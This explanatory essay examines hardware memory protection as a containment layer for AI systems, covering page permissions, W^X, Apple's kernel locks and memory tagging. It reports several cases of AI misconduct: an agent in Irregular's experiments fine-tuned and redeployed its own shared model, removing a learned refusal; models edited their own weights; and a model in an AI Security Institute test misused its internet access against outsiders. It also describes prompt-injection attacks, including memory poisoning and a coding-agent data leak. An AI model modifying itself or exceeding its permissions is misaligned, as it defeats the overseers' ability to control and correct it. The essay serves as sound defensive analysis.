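# Separating programs from data in hardware as a way to contain AI systems

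## What does it mean to keep programs and data apart in memory?

Memory protection is a hardware feature that limits which parts of memory a running program may read, change or execute. Laptops, phones and servers all have it. Its usual purpose is to stop a faulty or hostile program from damaging the operating system or other programs on the same machine. For AI systems, a further question is whether a fixed hardware rule can limit what a trained system alters, whatever it learned in training.

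A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. They do nothing until an ordinary program, the inference code, reads them and does the arithmetic. While a language model runs, this program also keeps a working memory of the context processed so far, called the KV cache. For a model to "change its own weights" or "switch off a monitor", a processor has to carry out an instruction that writes to some memory address. Memory protection acts on that instruction, whether it belongs to the inference code or to another program that the model's output started.

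Many protections around AI models are learned safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or train a second model to classify the first one's output. It is hard to predict how these safeguards will behave on unfamiliar inputs. A memory-permission check, which involves no training, compares a few stored bits with the kind of access attempted and gives the same result whatever the prompt contained. Memory protection is a candidate for a containment layer, a mechanism outside the model that limits what the model can read, change or reach. But the check ignores purpose, so it treats a harmless write and a harmful write to the same address the same way, and it doesn't detect a harmful sentence in the model's permitted output.

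### One memory or two

Nearly all general-purpose computers descend from the design in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which the mathematician John von Neumann circulated in 1945. The EDVAC was the planned successor to ENIAC, which operators programmed with cables and switches. The new design put instructions and numbers in one electronic memory for economy. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, by the historians Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), recounts that von Neumann expected the data to need a huge memory and the program a small one, and found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". J. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's designers, gave a second reason in 1946. The proportion of program to data varies from problem to problem, and a shared memory lets the user choose the split.

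When instructions are stored in the same memory as numbers, a program can handle the instructions as numbers too. According to the University of Vermont's *Stored program paradigm*, programs can then modify, move or even generate other programs.

The 1945 EDVAC design separated instructions from data more strictly than its reputation suggests. Haigh and colleagues point out that one bit in each 32-bit word marked it as instruction or data. A write to a data word replaced all of it, but a write to an instruction word replaced only the address. A program could therefore change where an instruction fetched its number or where a jump led (which it had to do to end a loop), but it could not turn a subtraction into a jump. Later machines modeled on EDVAC dropped this rule, as did the design from von Neumann's own group at the Institute for Advanced Study. New instructions for branching and addressing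 soon removed most of the reasons for programs to rewrite themselves.

Systems software still needs to change the code in memory. A loader has to put a program's instructions there before they can run, and an operating system routinely replaces old code with new. Any rule against altering code therefore needs an exception for these programs, and much of modern computer security depends on which software is given that exception.

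The alternative is the Harvard architecture, which has physically separate memories for instructions and data. It is named after the Harvard Mark I, which read instructions from punched paper tape and kept its numbers in electromechanical counters. Programs on the Mark I could not access the tape as data. *The Myth of the Harvard Architecture* (Pawson, 2022) traces the name to microcontroller design decades after the machine was built.

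In a strict Harvard machine, the two memories have separate sets of addresses. Instruction address zero and data address zero are different places, and an ordinary write instruction cannot specify a location in the code memory. This looks like the barrier that containment needs, though engineers mostly chose it for speed. A processor with two memories can fetch its next instruction while it reads a number, whereas in a single-memory machine both accesses wait for the same path. Here too there is an exception, because many microcontrollers with a Harvard layout include a special operation for rewriting their program memory, without which their software could never be updated.

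Modern processors combine the two designs. They have separate caches (small, fast memories close to the processor) for instructions and data, as in a Harvard machine, but a single main memory that holds both, as in a von Neumann machine. Separate caches make the processor faster, but a program can still write new instructions as data and run them, provided the software first makes the two caches agree. Just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs, depend on this. The separation that matters for security comes from permissions attached to regions of the shared memory.

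### Pages, permissions and privilege

The processor divides memory into pages, typically of 4 kilobytes each. Each program uses its own addresses, and the operating system keeps a page table that maps them to physical memory and records what the program may do with each page. The table has several layers, each pointing to the next; Linux allows for five, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables*. A circuit called the memory management unit, or MMU, translates every address the program uses and checks that the table allows the access. It keeps recent translations in a small cache, so most accesses don't require going through the layers.

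On the processors that Intel's developer manual describes, each permission is a single bit in the page table. One bit marks the page as present in memory, another allows writes to it, and a third lets ordinary programs access it. The execute-disable bit stops the processor from fetching instructions from the page. The basic scheme has no bit for reading, so any program allowed to access a page can read it.

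The bit that opens a page to ordinary programs relies on privilege levels. A processor runs ordinary programs in user mode and the kernel, the core of the operating system, in supervisor mode. Only supervisor-mode code can access the page tables, which are stored in pages closed to user programs. On Intel's processors, the kernel can write to a read-only page unless a control flag is set. User programs can't change a read-only page, but the kernel can, because it can clear that flag or edit the page's table entry.

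Operating systems combine these bits into a rule known as W^X ("write xor execute"): a page may be writable or executable but never both. Code pages can then be read and executed, while data pages can be read and written. An attacker who places instructions in a data page cannot run them, and cannot overwrite the instructions in a code page. Under this rule, a just-in-time compiler must write its output to a writable page and then have the operating system make that page executable and no longer writable. W^X does not prevent code reuse, in which an attacker makes a program misbehave by running its existing instructions in an unintended order.

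### One refused write

Suppose that a program in user mode tries to write to a page that it may only read.

1. The program reaches an instruction to store a value at some address.
2. The MMU looks for that address among its recent translations and, if it finds none, walks through the page table.
3. The table entry shows a page that is present and open to user programs, with the write bit at zero. The processor abandons the instruction before any byte on the page changes.
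4. The processor raises a page fault. It saves the offending address in a register and assembles an error code whose bits describe the attempt: 1 for a permission violation (a missing page would give 0), 2 for a write, 4 for user mode. The sum here is 7.
5. The processor switches to supervisor mode and passes control to the kernel's fault handler.
6. The handler compares the address and the code with the kernel's own records and acts on them. Faced with a plain violation, Linux sends the program a signal that normally ends it. Programmers know the result as a segmentation fault.

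Hardware carries out steps 2 to 5, but software handles the last step and doesn't have to end the program. Copy-on-write, described in Binghamton University's teaching notes, is the standard example. When a Linux program duplicates itself, parent and child at first share the same pages of memory. The first time either tries to change a shared page, the attempt causes a fault, and the kernel makes a private copy and lets the write go ahead there. If the kernel set up a model's weights this way, a program that wrote to them would get its own altered copy and compute with it from then on, while the original stayed intact. Blocking the write in hardware therefore keeps the program from using altered weights only if the kernel treats the attempt as an error.

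### Four pages of an AI system

A toy example shows the page permissions that apply to an AI system's inference program. The program runs in user mode, and the example has one page of each kind, all in main memory.

| Page | Read | Write | Execute | What happens when the program writes to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | yes | no | yes | Page fault, error code 7 |
| Weights | yes | no | no | Page fault, error code 7 |
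| KV cache | yes | yes | no | The write succeeds |
| Operating-system code | no | no | no | Page fault, error code 7 |

The three faults are on different pages but have the same code, because the code describes the attempted access, not the page's permissions. The kernel uses the saved address to tell the cases apart. If the program tried to run the contents of the KV cache as instructions, the code would be 21, the sum of 1 for the violation, 4 for user mode and 16 for an instruction fetch.

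Real systems differ mainly in scale. A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each fills about 3.4 million pages of 4 kilobytes, or fewer than 7,000 of the 2-megabyte pages that Intel's processors also support. The permission bits work the same way on every page. The KV cache row shows the limit of the idea, because a model needs some writable memory to run.

The weights row also shows the difference between integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody changes the data without permission, and confidentiality means that nobody reads it without permission. A read-only page stops the program from changing the weights but doesn't keep them confidential, because the inference code has to read every weight it uses. If that program also has a network connection, no page permission stops it from sending the weights elsewhere. A side channel, in which the timing or some physical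 effect of a computation leaks information, can also expose a secret without changing the data.

For containment, integrity usually comes first, and it must cover more than the weights. Freezing the weights keeps the model as its developers tested it. Preventing the model from interfering with a monitor or a log also requires protecting other programs' pages and files, which need their own entries.

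### Devices that bypass the processor

The page tables described so far govern instructions that run on the central processor. Disks, network cards and other devices can also read and write main memory without passing through the processor's MMU, so a read-only bit in a program's page table has no effect on them. A second circuit, the IOMMU, checks each device's accesses against tables set up by the kernel, or by a hypervisor (privileged software that runs other systems and controls their access to hardware) where one is present. If those tables expose all of memory, a device can overwrite a page that no user program could access.

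This matters for AI because the arithmetic for most large models runs on one such device, the graphics processing unit (GPU). A GPU performs thousands of simple operations in parallel, which suits the long series of multiplications in a neural network. A data-centre GPU has its own memory, separate from main memory. Software on the central processor copies the weights into GPU memory, which normally also holds the KV cache, and starts the programs that run on the GPU. The processor's read-only bit protects any copy of the weights left in main memory, but the GPU accesses the copy in use through its own address translation, which does not necessarily offer the same permissions.

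### Anderson's three requirements

Hardware checks of this kind, and the standard for judging them, predate worries about AI by half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked about shared computers. The panel was concerned about malicious users who have legitimate accounts and can write and run arbitrary programs. Keeping outsiders off the machine does not stop such users, so the defence had to be in whatever controls programs as they run. The panel proposed checking every reference by any program to data, a device or another program against a list of authorised references, and called this idea the reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) described the mechanism that implements it as a device for the "containment of programs in execution", which is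 close to what AI researchers now mean by containment.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism.

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If checking stops for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

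A commercial system of the time failed all three. The HIS 635 computer had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, a crude precursor of page permissions. But its operating system, GCOS III, mostly ran with that check suspended, even when acting on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism could address this, but the mechanism would then contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against GCOS III.

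Page protection on a modern processor does better, except on size. The MMU checks every access that a user program makes, and no user program can rewrite the page tables. But the kernel fills in those tables, so it is part of the mechanism, and the Linux kernel has millions of lines of source code. A protection's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. In the four-page example, this includes the processor, the memory chips, the kernel and the firmware that starts the machine, plus the IOMMU and its tables if devices are attached. It does not include the model, because the check on a write to the weights page gives the same result whatever the weights encode.

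The third requirement is also the one that a learned safeguard is furthest from meeting. Anderson harshly criticised the use of trial attacks to show that a system is secure. Every known "tiger team", a group assigned to break into a system, had succeeded, and a failure would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. Testers who probe a model's refusals can likewise find prompts that defeat the safeguard, but they learn little from failed attempts about the prompts they did not try. Nobody can analyse billions of weights as completely as engineers can analyse a small circuit.

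All three requirements depend on an assumption in Anderson's model that the hardware works properly or tolerates its own faults. The panel thought this reasonable because large shared systems had had only a few isolated incidents that mattered for security. The assumption has since become less safe for memory chips. In the fault called Rowhammer, heavy access to some rows of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows, so a read-only page can change without any write for the MMU to check.

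## Which parts of an AI system can be made unwritable, and what stays open?

Anderson's panel assumed that the hardware blocks every write to a read-only page. If it does, how well this contains an AI system depends on which parts can be made read-only while the system still does its job, and on how much the system can do with those parts locked.

### Weights as data and weights as a program

To the MMU, weights are data, which is why the weights page in the earlier example had no execute permission.

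The weights determine what the system does. The inference code runs the same loop over a helpful model and over a copy retrained to be harmful, so swapping one weights file for the other changes the system's behaviour without changing any executable page. In this sense, the weights are a program and the inference code is its interpreter, software that reads another program as data and carries it out.

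Whether engineers count a model's weights as code or data affects what they lock, because W^X forbids writes to code but allows writes to data. If they count the weights as data, W^X gives them no reason to make the weights unwritable. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for dangerous AI models that includes a rule with this limitation. The MMU stops the processor cores that run the model from creating new executable pages or writing to existing ones, so that the model cannot inject new code to improve itself. This rule alone would not prevent a change to the weights, because the change would involve no executable page.

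Engineers who count the weights as a program will protect them like code, making them read-only once the loader finishes and allowing only one named piece of software to replace them. Page permissions support this because the write bit and the execute bit are independent, so weights can be read-only without being executable. Some designs go further and fix the weights in silicon. For containment, it is better to treat the weights as a program, because the aim is to protect whatever determines behaviour.

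### What has to stay writable

Ordinary inference never writes to the weights. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, the inference code passes numbers that represent the text through a series of layers. At each layer it reads weights, multiplies, and writes the results to scratch memory and to the KV cache. Then it picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The whole process has the form

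next token = f(text so far; W)

where W stands for the weights. The text grows and W stays the same, so locking the weights costs nothing in accuracy.

Training has a different form:

W_new = W_old − η ∇ℓ(W_old)

The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicted some training text. The gradient ∇ℓ shows how the loss changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Every step writes to the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, uses the same kind of update.

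An AI agent, meaning a model that works through software tools over many steps, has more writable parts than a simple chatbot.

| Part | What writes it | When | Can it be read-only while the model runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Loader, sometimes a compiler | At start-up | Yes |
| Weights | Training software, then the loader | Before release and at each update | Yes, for ordinary inference |
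| KV cache | Inference code | At every token | No |
| Stored agent memory | Agent software, following the model's output | During and between tasks | Only if the agent keeps no new notes |
| Scripts written through tools | File and command tools, following the model's output | During a task | No, though other limits can apply when they run |
| Training state (gradients, optimiser records, checkpoints) | Training software | At every training step | An inference server can do without it |

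Some inference software compiles GPU programs as it starts, so the operator can lock the code only after that step.

W^X does not restrict scripts. A Python script is text, which the MMU treats as data. The Python interpreter, whose own instructions are on ordinary executable pages, reads the script and carries it out. A model with access to a command line can therefore write a new program and run it while every page on the machine obeys W^X. Scripts have to be limited in other ways, such as by restricting the files and network connections that the interpreter can reach.

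Stored memory causes a different problem, because outside text can end up in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, analyses eleven attacks on deployed agents. In one of them, material from an untrusted document or website got into the stored memories of the ChatGPT app for macOS, and the app then leaked the user's later conversations. The app failed to keep outside text separate from memories that it treated as a trusted record of the user's preferences. An operator can put an agent's human-written instructions in read-only files and leave only its notes writable. This protects the instructions, but outside text can still reach the agent through its notes.

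### How much memory is writable

Take a model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each. The weights fill 140 GB, and all of it can be read-only.

The size of the KV cache depends on the model's layout. Suppose this one has 80 layers. At each layer, a step called attention relates every token to the tokens before it. For each token it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in each of 8 key-value heads, which are parallel copies of the calculation. Each list has 128 numbers of 2 bytes. The cache then needs

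2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

or about 33 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Of the 173 GB in total, about 81% can be read-only.

That share is for a single conversation. All conversations on a server can use one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. The caches for five conversations of this length take up about 164 GB, which is more than the weights, so most of the memory on a busy server may have to stay writable. Anything that writes to a conversation's cache can change what the model produces next, much as a different prompt would.

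### Models that update their weights in use

The table's "yes" for weights depends on the model staying fixed after release, but a growing body of research is about models that keep learning. In test-time training, a model learns from the text it is processing. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model with 3 billion weights that reads its context in batches of about 1,000 tokens. After each batch, it takes a training step based on how well it predicted that text, which stores what it has read in its weights. It does the same with each full batch of its own output. With a context of 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a model with ordinary attention.

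Language models consist of repeated blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Tandon and colleagues update only MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks. They freeze the other kinds of layer because updating them made training unstable. They also added a second MLP layer to each of those last blocks, which stays fixed to keep what the model learned before release.

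Other versions also limit which weights are written. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, changes one matrix in the MLP blocks and can be added to existing models without retraining them from scratch. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) stores what the model reads in a set of "fast weights" that later tokens use. According to *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), updating all the weights is impractical for long texts because every change invalidates the KV cache. One update over 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. The paper's method changes only the weights that form attention's queries, which leaves the cache valid.

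The researchers chose these limits for speed and stability, but page permissions could match them, with the frozen layers on read-only pages and the fast weights on writable ones. The drawback is that some of the weights that determine behaviour would then be writable, and each conversation would need its own copy of them. If a tenth of the 70-billion-weight model were writable, each copy would take up 14 GB.

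Checking the released file cannot replace protecting the weights in memory. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used models whose files store each weight as a 4-bit code. Each code covers a small range of values, and their method adds new knowledge by moving weights within those ranges, so rounding the updated weights gives back exactly the released codes. On published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method stored between 83% and 99% of a collection of real facts. Liu and colleagues state that the updated model is a different function and that tests of the release do not carry over to it. The file can therefore pass every integrity check while the model in memory is one that nobody has tested. Locking the memory pages that hold the loaded weights against writes would prevent this, provided the loader is trustworthy.

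A model can also make the changes itself. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes experiments in which a model edited its own weights and repaired a damaged copy of itself. A model cannot edit its loaded weights in place if its tools have no write access to them.

Blocking writes to the running copy of a model doesn't by itself stop an agent from training a new version and deploying it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes experiments in which one model powered both a coding agent and the application that the agent maintained. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent fine-tuned the shared model and deployed the new version for both the application and future instances of itself. Agents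 were more likely to propose this when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. In further tests, such an update removed a refusal that the model had learned.

Making the running model's memory pages read-only would not have stopped that agent, because it had the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy a retrained model, which would be loaded into new pages. A barrier against self-modification therefore has to protect the stored weights file and restrict who can load another one.

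Many systems can still do without continuous updates. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes further training existing models only on data from after their original cut-off date. Accuracy on questions about the earlier period also rose in five of six models, so the new knowledge did not displace the old. An operator could update a model this way periodically and keep its weights read-only between releases.

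How much a model loses by having unwritable weights depends on what changes in its surroundings. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods that change the weights with methods that change only the prompt. The prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Online reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to a reward, handled changes in knowledge best, though noisy rewards disrupted it.

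*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that learn from feedback during deployment while their weights stay frozen. If this works well, operators have less need for writable weights. But it also means an agent's behaviour can drift over months without any change to its weights.

### Instructions that arrive as text

The strongest objection to relying on read-only weights is that a model's behaviour can change completely without any write that the hardware forbids. A Python interpreter does whatever a new script specifies, even though the interpreter's own code never changes. A language model is also a fixed program that takes instructions as input, so the same weights can translate a letter or write a virus scanner, depending on the prompt.

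Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) take the comparison further in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, treating the model as a processor, the KV cache as its cache and the context window (the text the model can take into account at once) as main memory. They stress that this is an analogy. In it, the prompt is the program, and locking the weights is like fixing a processor's circuits, which determines how instructions run but does little to determine which ones will arrive.

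Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting is Turing-complete, which means it can express any computation a computer can perform. A single Transformer (the standard design for language models) with a fixed, finite set of weights is enough. For every computable function φ, there is a prompt π such that the model, given π followed by any input x, writes a text containing φ(x).

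The proof constructs the Transformer explicitly. The prompt encodes a list of simple instructions for an imaginary machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. An instruction can move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current cell, or halt. The Transformer carries out the instructions one step at a time and records each step as text. It can determine what the tapes contain at any point by reading this record. A function that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, needs on the order of t log t written steps.

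Qiu and colleagues proved the theorem for a model whose weights they designed themselves, not for a trained one, and they assumed exact arithmetic. Their model also needs room for a record of any length, whereas real context windows are limited. But the theorem does show that freezing a model's weights does not by itself fix its range of behaviour. The tapes in the proof exist only in the generated text, which a real system holds in its KV cache, and that memory must stay writable for inference to run.

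### Do language models keep instructions and data apart?

The interpreter argument would matter less if a model followed instructions only from authorised people and treated everything else it read as data. Prompt injection attacks exploit the lack of this separation by getting the model to follow instructions in text it should only process, such as an email or web page.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures how well language models make that separation. The researchers gave each model a task and some data, and added a short, unrelated request called a probe. In one example, the task was to judge the sentiment of a business report, and the probe asked for the name of a group of crows. The word "murder" in the answer showed that the model had carried out the probe. The researchers tested each probe twice, once among the instructions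 and once in the data. The separation score is the percentage of probes answered among the instructions that the model did not also answer in the data, so full separation would score 100%.

Across 9,160 examples, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13% and 73%. Careful prompts raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, but it still carried out hundreds of probes in the data, and it had helped to generate the test set. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven smaller models from 37.5% to 95.5% but made them less useful, as they answered 50% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 68%.

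In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build the separation into the model's design. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to that list when the token belongs to the data, so the same word is represented differently as data than as an instruction. The software around the model assigns each token's role, and text inside a document cannot change it. In models with 7 to 13 billion weights, separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The average success rate of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another.

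From the first layer onward, a simple classifier could tell ASIDE's data tokens from its instruction tokens with 100% accuracy, yet the model still sometimes followed instructions in the data. An execute-disable bit works because a processor fetches instructions and reads data in separate operations, so the circuit can block the fetch. A language model puts every token through the same multiplications, so there is no separate operation to block. ASIDE's label is fixed, but its protection depends on how the model learned to respond to that label in training.

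Larger models are not reliably better at separating instructions from data. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with harmless distractions of the kind real documents contain, such as a leftover note to revise a paragraph. Each text had three, and a model passed only if it did the task correctly, kept the format and ignored all three. In the Qwen3 family, without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest. Reasoning helped some of the larger models, and additional training raised scores by up to 15.5%. None of the leading commercial models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, was fully robust. Newer models may do better, but that separation would still be learned.

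*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that two common measures, markers around untrusted text and labels for each speaker, are useful but do not form a hard boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a complete ban on new instructions would often be unwanted, since an agent that reads a project's documentation, for example, is supposed to follow the installation steps in it. A processor can refuse to execute anything on a data page because programs rarely need to run code from there, but agents constantly need to act on what they have just read.

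### Harm through permitted outputs

Even a model that followed only authorised instructions could do damage through the outputs it is supposed to produce. If someone asks the model for software and installs it, the code runs on another machine with that person's permissions. The page tables on the model's server can't restrict what the code does there.

Tool calls, in which a model's output causes other software to act, have a more direct effect. Another of the eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* led Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to leak confidential settings from a developer's machine. The rule for human approval failed to prevent this because it exempted a command that could send data out. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model misused the internet access it had been given by acting against people outside the test.

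A model with read-only weights can also influence the weights of newer models, because developers often train models on text that other models have written. The training set for the ASIDE experiments, for example, had 51,800 tasks with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. This influence happens through a training run that people start and approve.

None of the eleven attacks required access to the model's internals, so storing the weights in read-only memory would not have prevented any of them.

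### The case for a narrow guarantee

Locking the weights can be worthwhile even though it stops only some kinds of harm, because it makes recovery easier. An instruction in a prompt has no further effect inside the system once the operator clears the KV cache and any stored memory, and the model that restarts is the one the developers tested. Altered weights survive a restart, and in Irregular's experiments they affected every service and agent that used the model. Irregular adds that the full effects of altering the weights are hard to determine.

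Locked weights also fit the advice in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* to treat the model as an untrusted component, with limits that hold whether it misbehaves because of an attacker, an error or a misaligned objective. With code and weights locked, defenders can concentrate on the files, commands, network connections and stored state through which an agent affects anything else. A reference monitor of the kind Anderson described can check each request at these interfaces, but it enforces only the policy it has, so if that policy grants internet access, the monitor will allow harmful uses that fit the rules.

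An access policy is difficult to write for most of what an agent does, because users describe tasks in ordinary language and the permissions an agent needs can change halfway through a job. The rule for model weights is much simpler. No program may write to the memory pages that hold them, and only an approved release may replace them. This rule stays the same for every task, and nobody has to interpret a request to apply it.

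## What do processors and operating systems enforce, and where does that stop?

Page permissions can express a rule such as "no program may write to the weights", but software sets those permissions and can change them. Since 2000, designers of processors and operating systems have reduced the amount of software that can do so. They mainly wanted to stop attackers from running their own code, so most of the resulting mechanisms protect code, though some could also protect weights.

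### How W^X became standard

In 2000, the page tables of ordinary PCs had no bit to forbid execution. If a program could read a page, the processor would also run instructions from it. Attackers exploited this by putting instructions in the data they sent to a program, then using a bug in the program to make the processor run them.

That October a group of developers released a Linux patch against such attacks, in a short message titled *announcing PaX* (2000). The patch let programs read certain pages of memory but not run them. Griffiths (2000), replying on the same mailing list, quoted the group's description of this as "a non-trivial task", since the page-table format had no way to mark a page as readable but not executable. PC processors since the Pentium of 1993 had kept recent address translations in two caches, one for fetching instructions and one for reading data, and PaX enforced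 the restriction by making the two caches differ for those pages.

A program could still fill a writable page with instructions and then have the kernel make the page executable. PaX therefore also made the kernel block such permission changes. This broke legitimate programs that generate code as they run, so PaX let administrators relax the rule for individual programs.

OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix-like system, introduced the name W^X in version 3.3, which Miller (2003) announced in *OpenBSD 3.3 released*. The protection worked on four processor families whose MMUs could enforce an execute bit. It did not work on the two most common families of the time, Intel's and PowerPC, according to Help Net Security's *OpenBSD 3.3 has been released*. Six months later, *OpenBSD 3.4 RELEASED* (2003) promised a "best effort" version for Intel's processors, which moved code and data into separate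 parts of memory and limited where code could run. AMD and Intel then added an execute bit to their page tables, and Microsoft used it in the second service pack for Windows XP. In 2026 practically every phone, laptop and server has this bit, and the main operating systems use it by default.

W^X adds almost no overhead at run time, because the MMU looks up each page's permissions anyway. The overhead is highest for just-in-time compilers, which have to switch pages between writable and executable. Since 2017, Apple's chips have had a register that makes this switch without a call to the kernel.

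The weak point is still that a program can ask the kernel to change the permissions on its own pages, and Linux and Windows normally grant the request. Read-only weights therefore stay read-only only until the inference program, or an attacker who has taken it over, asks for write access. Since 2024, Linux has had a partial remedy that lets a program seal a range of its memory, after which the kernel rejects any change to the permissions there until the program ends. An inference program could seal its weights as soon as it had loaded them, although the kernel could still write to them.

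### Locking the operating system's own code

Apple's *Operating system integrity* describes Kernel Integrity Protection, a set of restrictions that apply even to the kernel. When an iPhone or a Mac with an Apple chip starts, a program called iBoot loads the kernel and its drivers into a reserved region of physical memory. Once the kernel has finished starting, the memory controller, which handles accesses to main memory, blocks all writes to that region. Apple also configures the MMU so that privileged code can run only from that region. These settings then stay locked until the next restart. Apple uses a similar scheme for the firmware of smaller processors on the same chip, such as the one that handles the image sensor.

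No software can lift this lock while the machine is running. Whoever controls what iBoot loads can still change the kernel, but only by restarting the machine. The lock adds little work at run time, and its main drawback is that every kernel update needs a restart.

Of the mechanisms in mass production, Apple's memory lock comes closest to enforcing the rule that containment needs. In principle, an operator could load a model's weights into a memory region, lock it and begin serving users. Restarting for each new release would be a minor inconvenience, since weights change only every few months. But Apple built the lock for its own kernel and drivers, which are far smaller than 140 GB of weights, and other companies make the chips that run the largest models.

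Locking the kernel's code does not protect its data, which includes the page tables of every user program. An attacker who can write to kernel data could edit those tables to gain access to any page. On Apple's later chips (the A15 and M2 onward), a separate program called the Secure Page Table Monitor therefore manages the page tables instead of the kernel. It runs at a higher privilege level than the kernel and protects the tables even if an attacker can write to kernel memory. Another program, with fewer privileges than the monitor, determines which code may run, so an attacker who takes over that program does not automatically control the page tables. This design comes closer than an ordinary kernel to meeting Anderson's third requirement, because the part that guards the tables can be much smaller than a kernel.

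On iPhones, the same system allows only signed code to run. Macs have the page-table protection but not the signature rule, because Apple designed macOS to run any code.

Windows can protect kernel code with a hypervisor, which runs beneath the kernel and keeps a second set of page tables that the kernel cannot edit. Kernel pages become executable only after software in an isolated area has checked the code's signature, and they can't be writable while they are executable. Even an attacker who controls the kernel's page tables therefore cannot add new kernel code. Windows 11 offers this protection as an option called Memory Integrity, which Microsoft switches on by default on many new PCs. Xcitium's *Apple Unveils Spyware-Resistant A19 Chips in iPhone 17 and Air* counts Memory Integrity as part of a wider move towards memory safety. An administrator can normally switch the feature off and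 restart. Some older drivers do not work with it, and it slows down older processors that lack hardware support.

Most AI servers run Linux, which also makes its kernel code read-only after start-up. In a standard installation, though, the kernel can make that code writable again.

### Memory tagging

Most objects in a program's memory are much smaller than a page, so one page may hold hundreds of them, all with the same permissions. A bug that writes past the end of one object damages the next without causing a page fault. Another common bug is using memory after the program has given it back and the system has reused it for something else. According to an estimate in Privacy Guides' *First Public Kernel Memory Exploit of on Apple's M5 Chip Found* (2026), memory bugs like these account for around 70% of all vulnerabilities.

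Memory tagging catches many memory errors as they happen. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains the method, which the chip designer Arm published in 2019. The allocator, the software that hands out memory, gives each piece a secret tag. The program's pointer to that piece (its stored address) carries the same tag. The hardware compares the two tags on every access and blocks the access if they differ. Neighbouring pieces always get different tags, so a write that spills into the next piece fails. The allocator changes the tag when it reuses a piece, so old pointers stop working.

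Arm's memory tags are 4 bits each, with one tag for every 16 bytes of memory, so storing them takes space equal to about 3% of the tagged memory. Four bits give only 16 values, so an attacker who guesses at random is right one time in 16. Most attacks therefore crash the program, but some can succeed, whereas a write to a read-only page fails every time. The protection also depends on keeping the tags secret, which is hard. Speculative execution has leaked them on some phones.

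Apple found Arm's first version of memory tagging too weak for defence. One of its modes reported errors late, which gave attackers a moment to act, and it did not check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Apple worked with Arm on a stricter version, which it released in September 2025 as Memory Integrity Enforcement. It is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes on the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, and Apple later brought it to Macs with the M5 chip. The page-table monitor protects the stored tags, so an attacker who controls the kernel cannot simply rewrite them. Apple says the system takes an "extraordinary" amount of chip area, processor speed and memory, but gives no figure. To reduce this overhead, it tags only small pieces of memory and relies on page permissions to protect large ones.

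Other phones had tagging earlier. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, already used it on Google's Pixel phones (The Eclectic Light Company, *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?*, 2025). Google also offers it to users who opt in to a programme for people at high risk.

Tagging would add little protection for the weights, because they sit in a few very large blocks and read-only pages already stop every write to them. Tagging would help containment mainly by protecting the kernel and the monitoring software, whose bugs could let an attacker change the page permissions.

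### CHERI

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) replaces the hard-to-guess tag with an exact check. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began the project in 2010. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is only a number, so a program can calculate any address. A CHERI pointer is a capability, which holds the address, the limits of the memory region it covers, and permissions such as read, write and execute. The processor checks the limits and permissions on every access.

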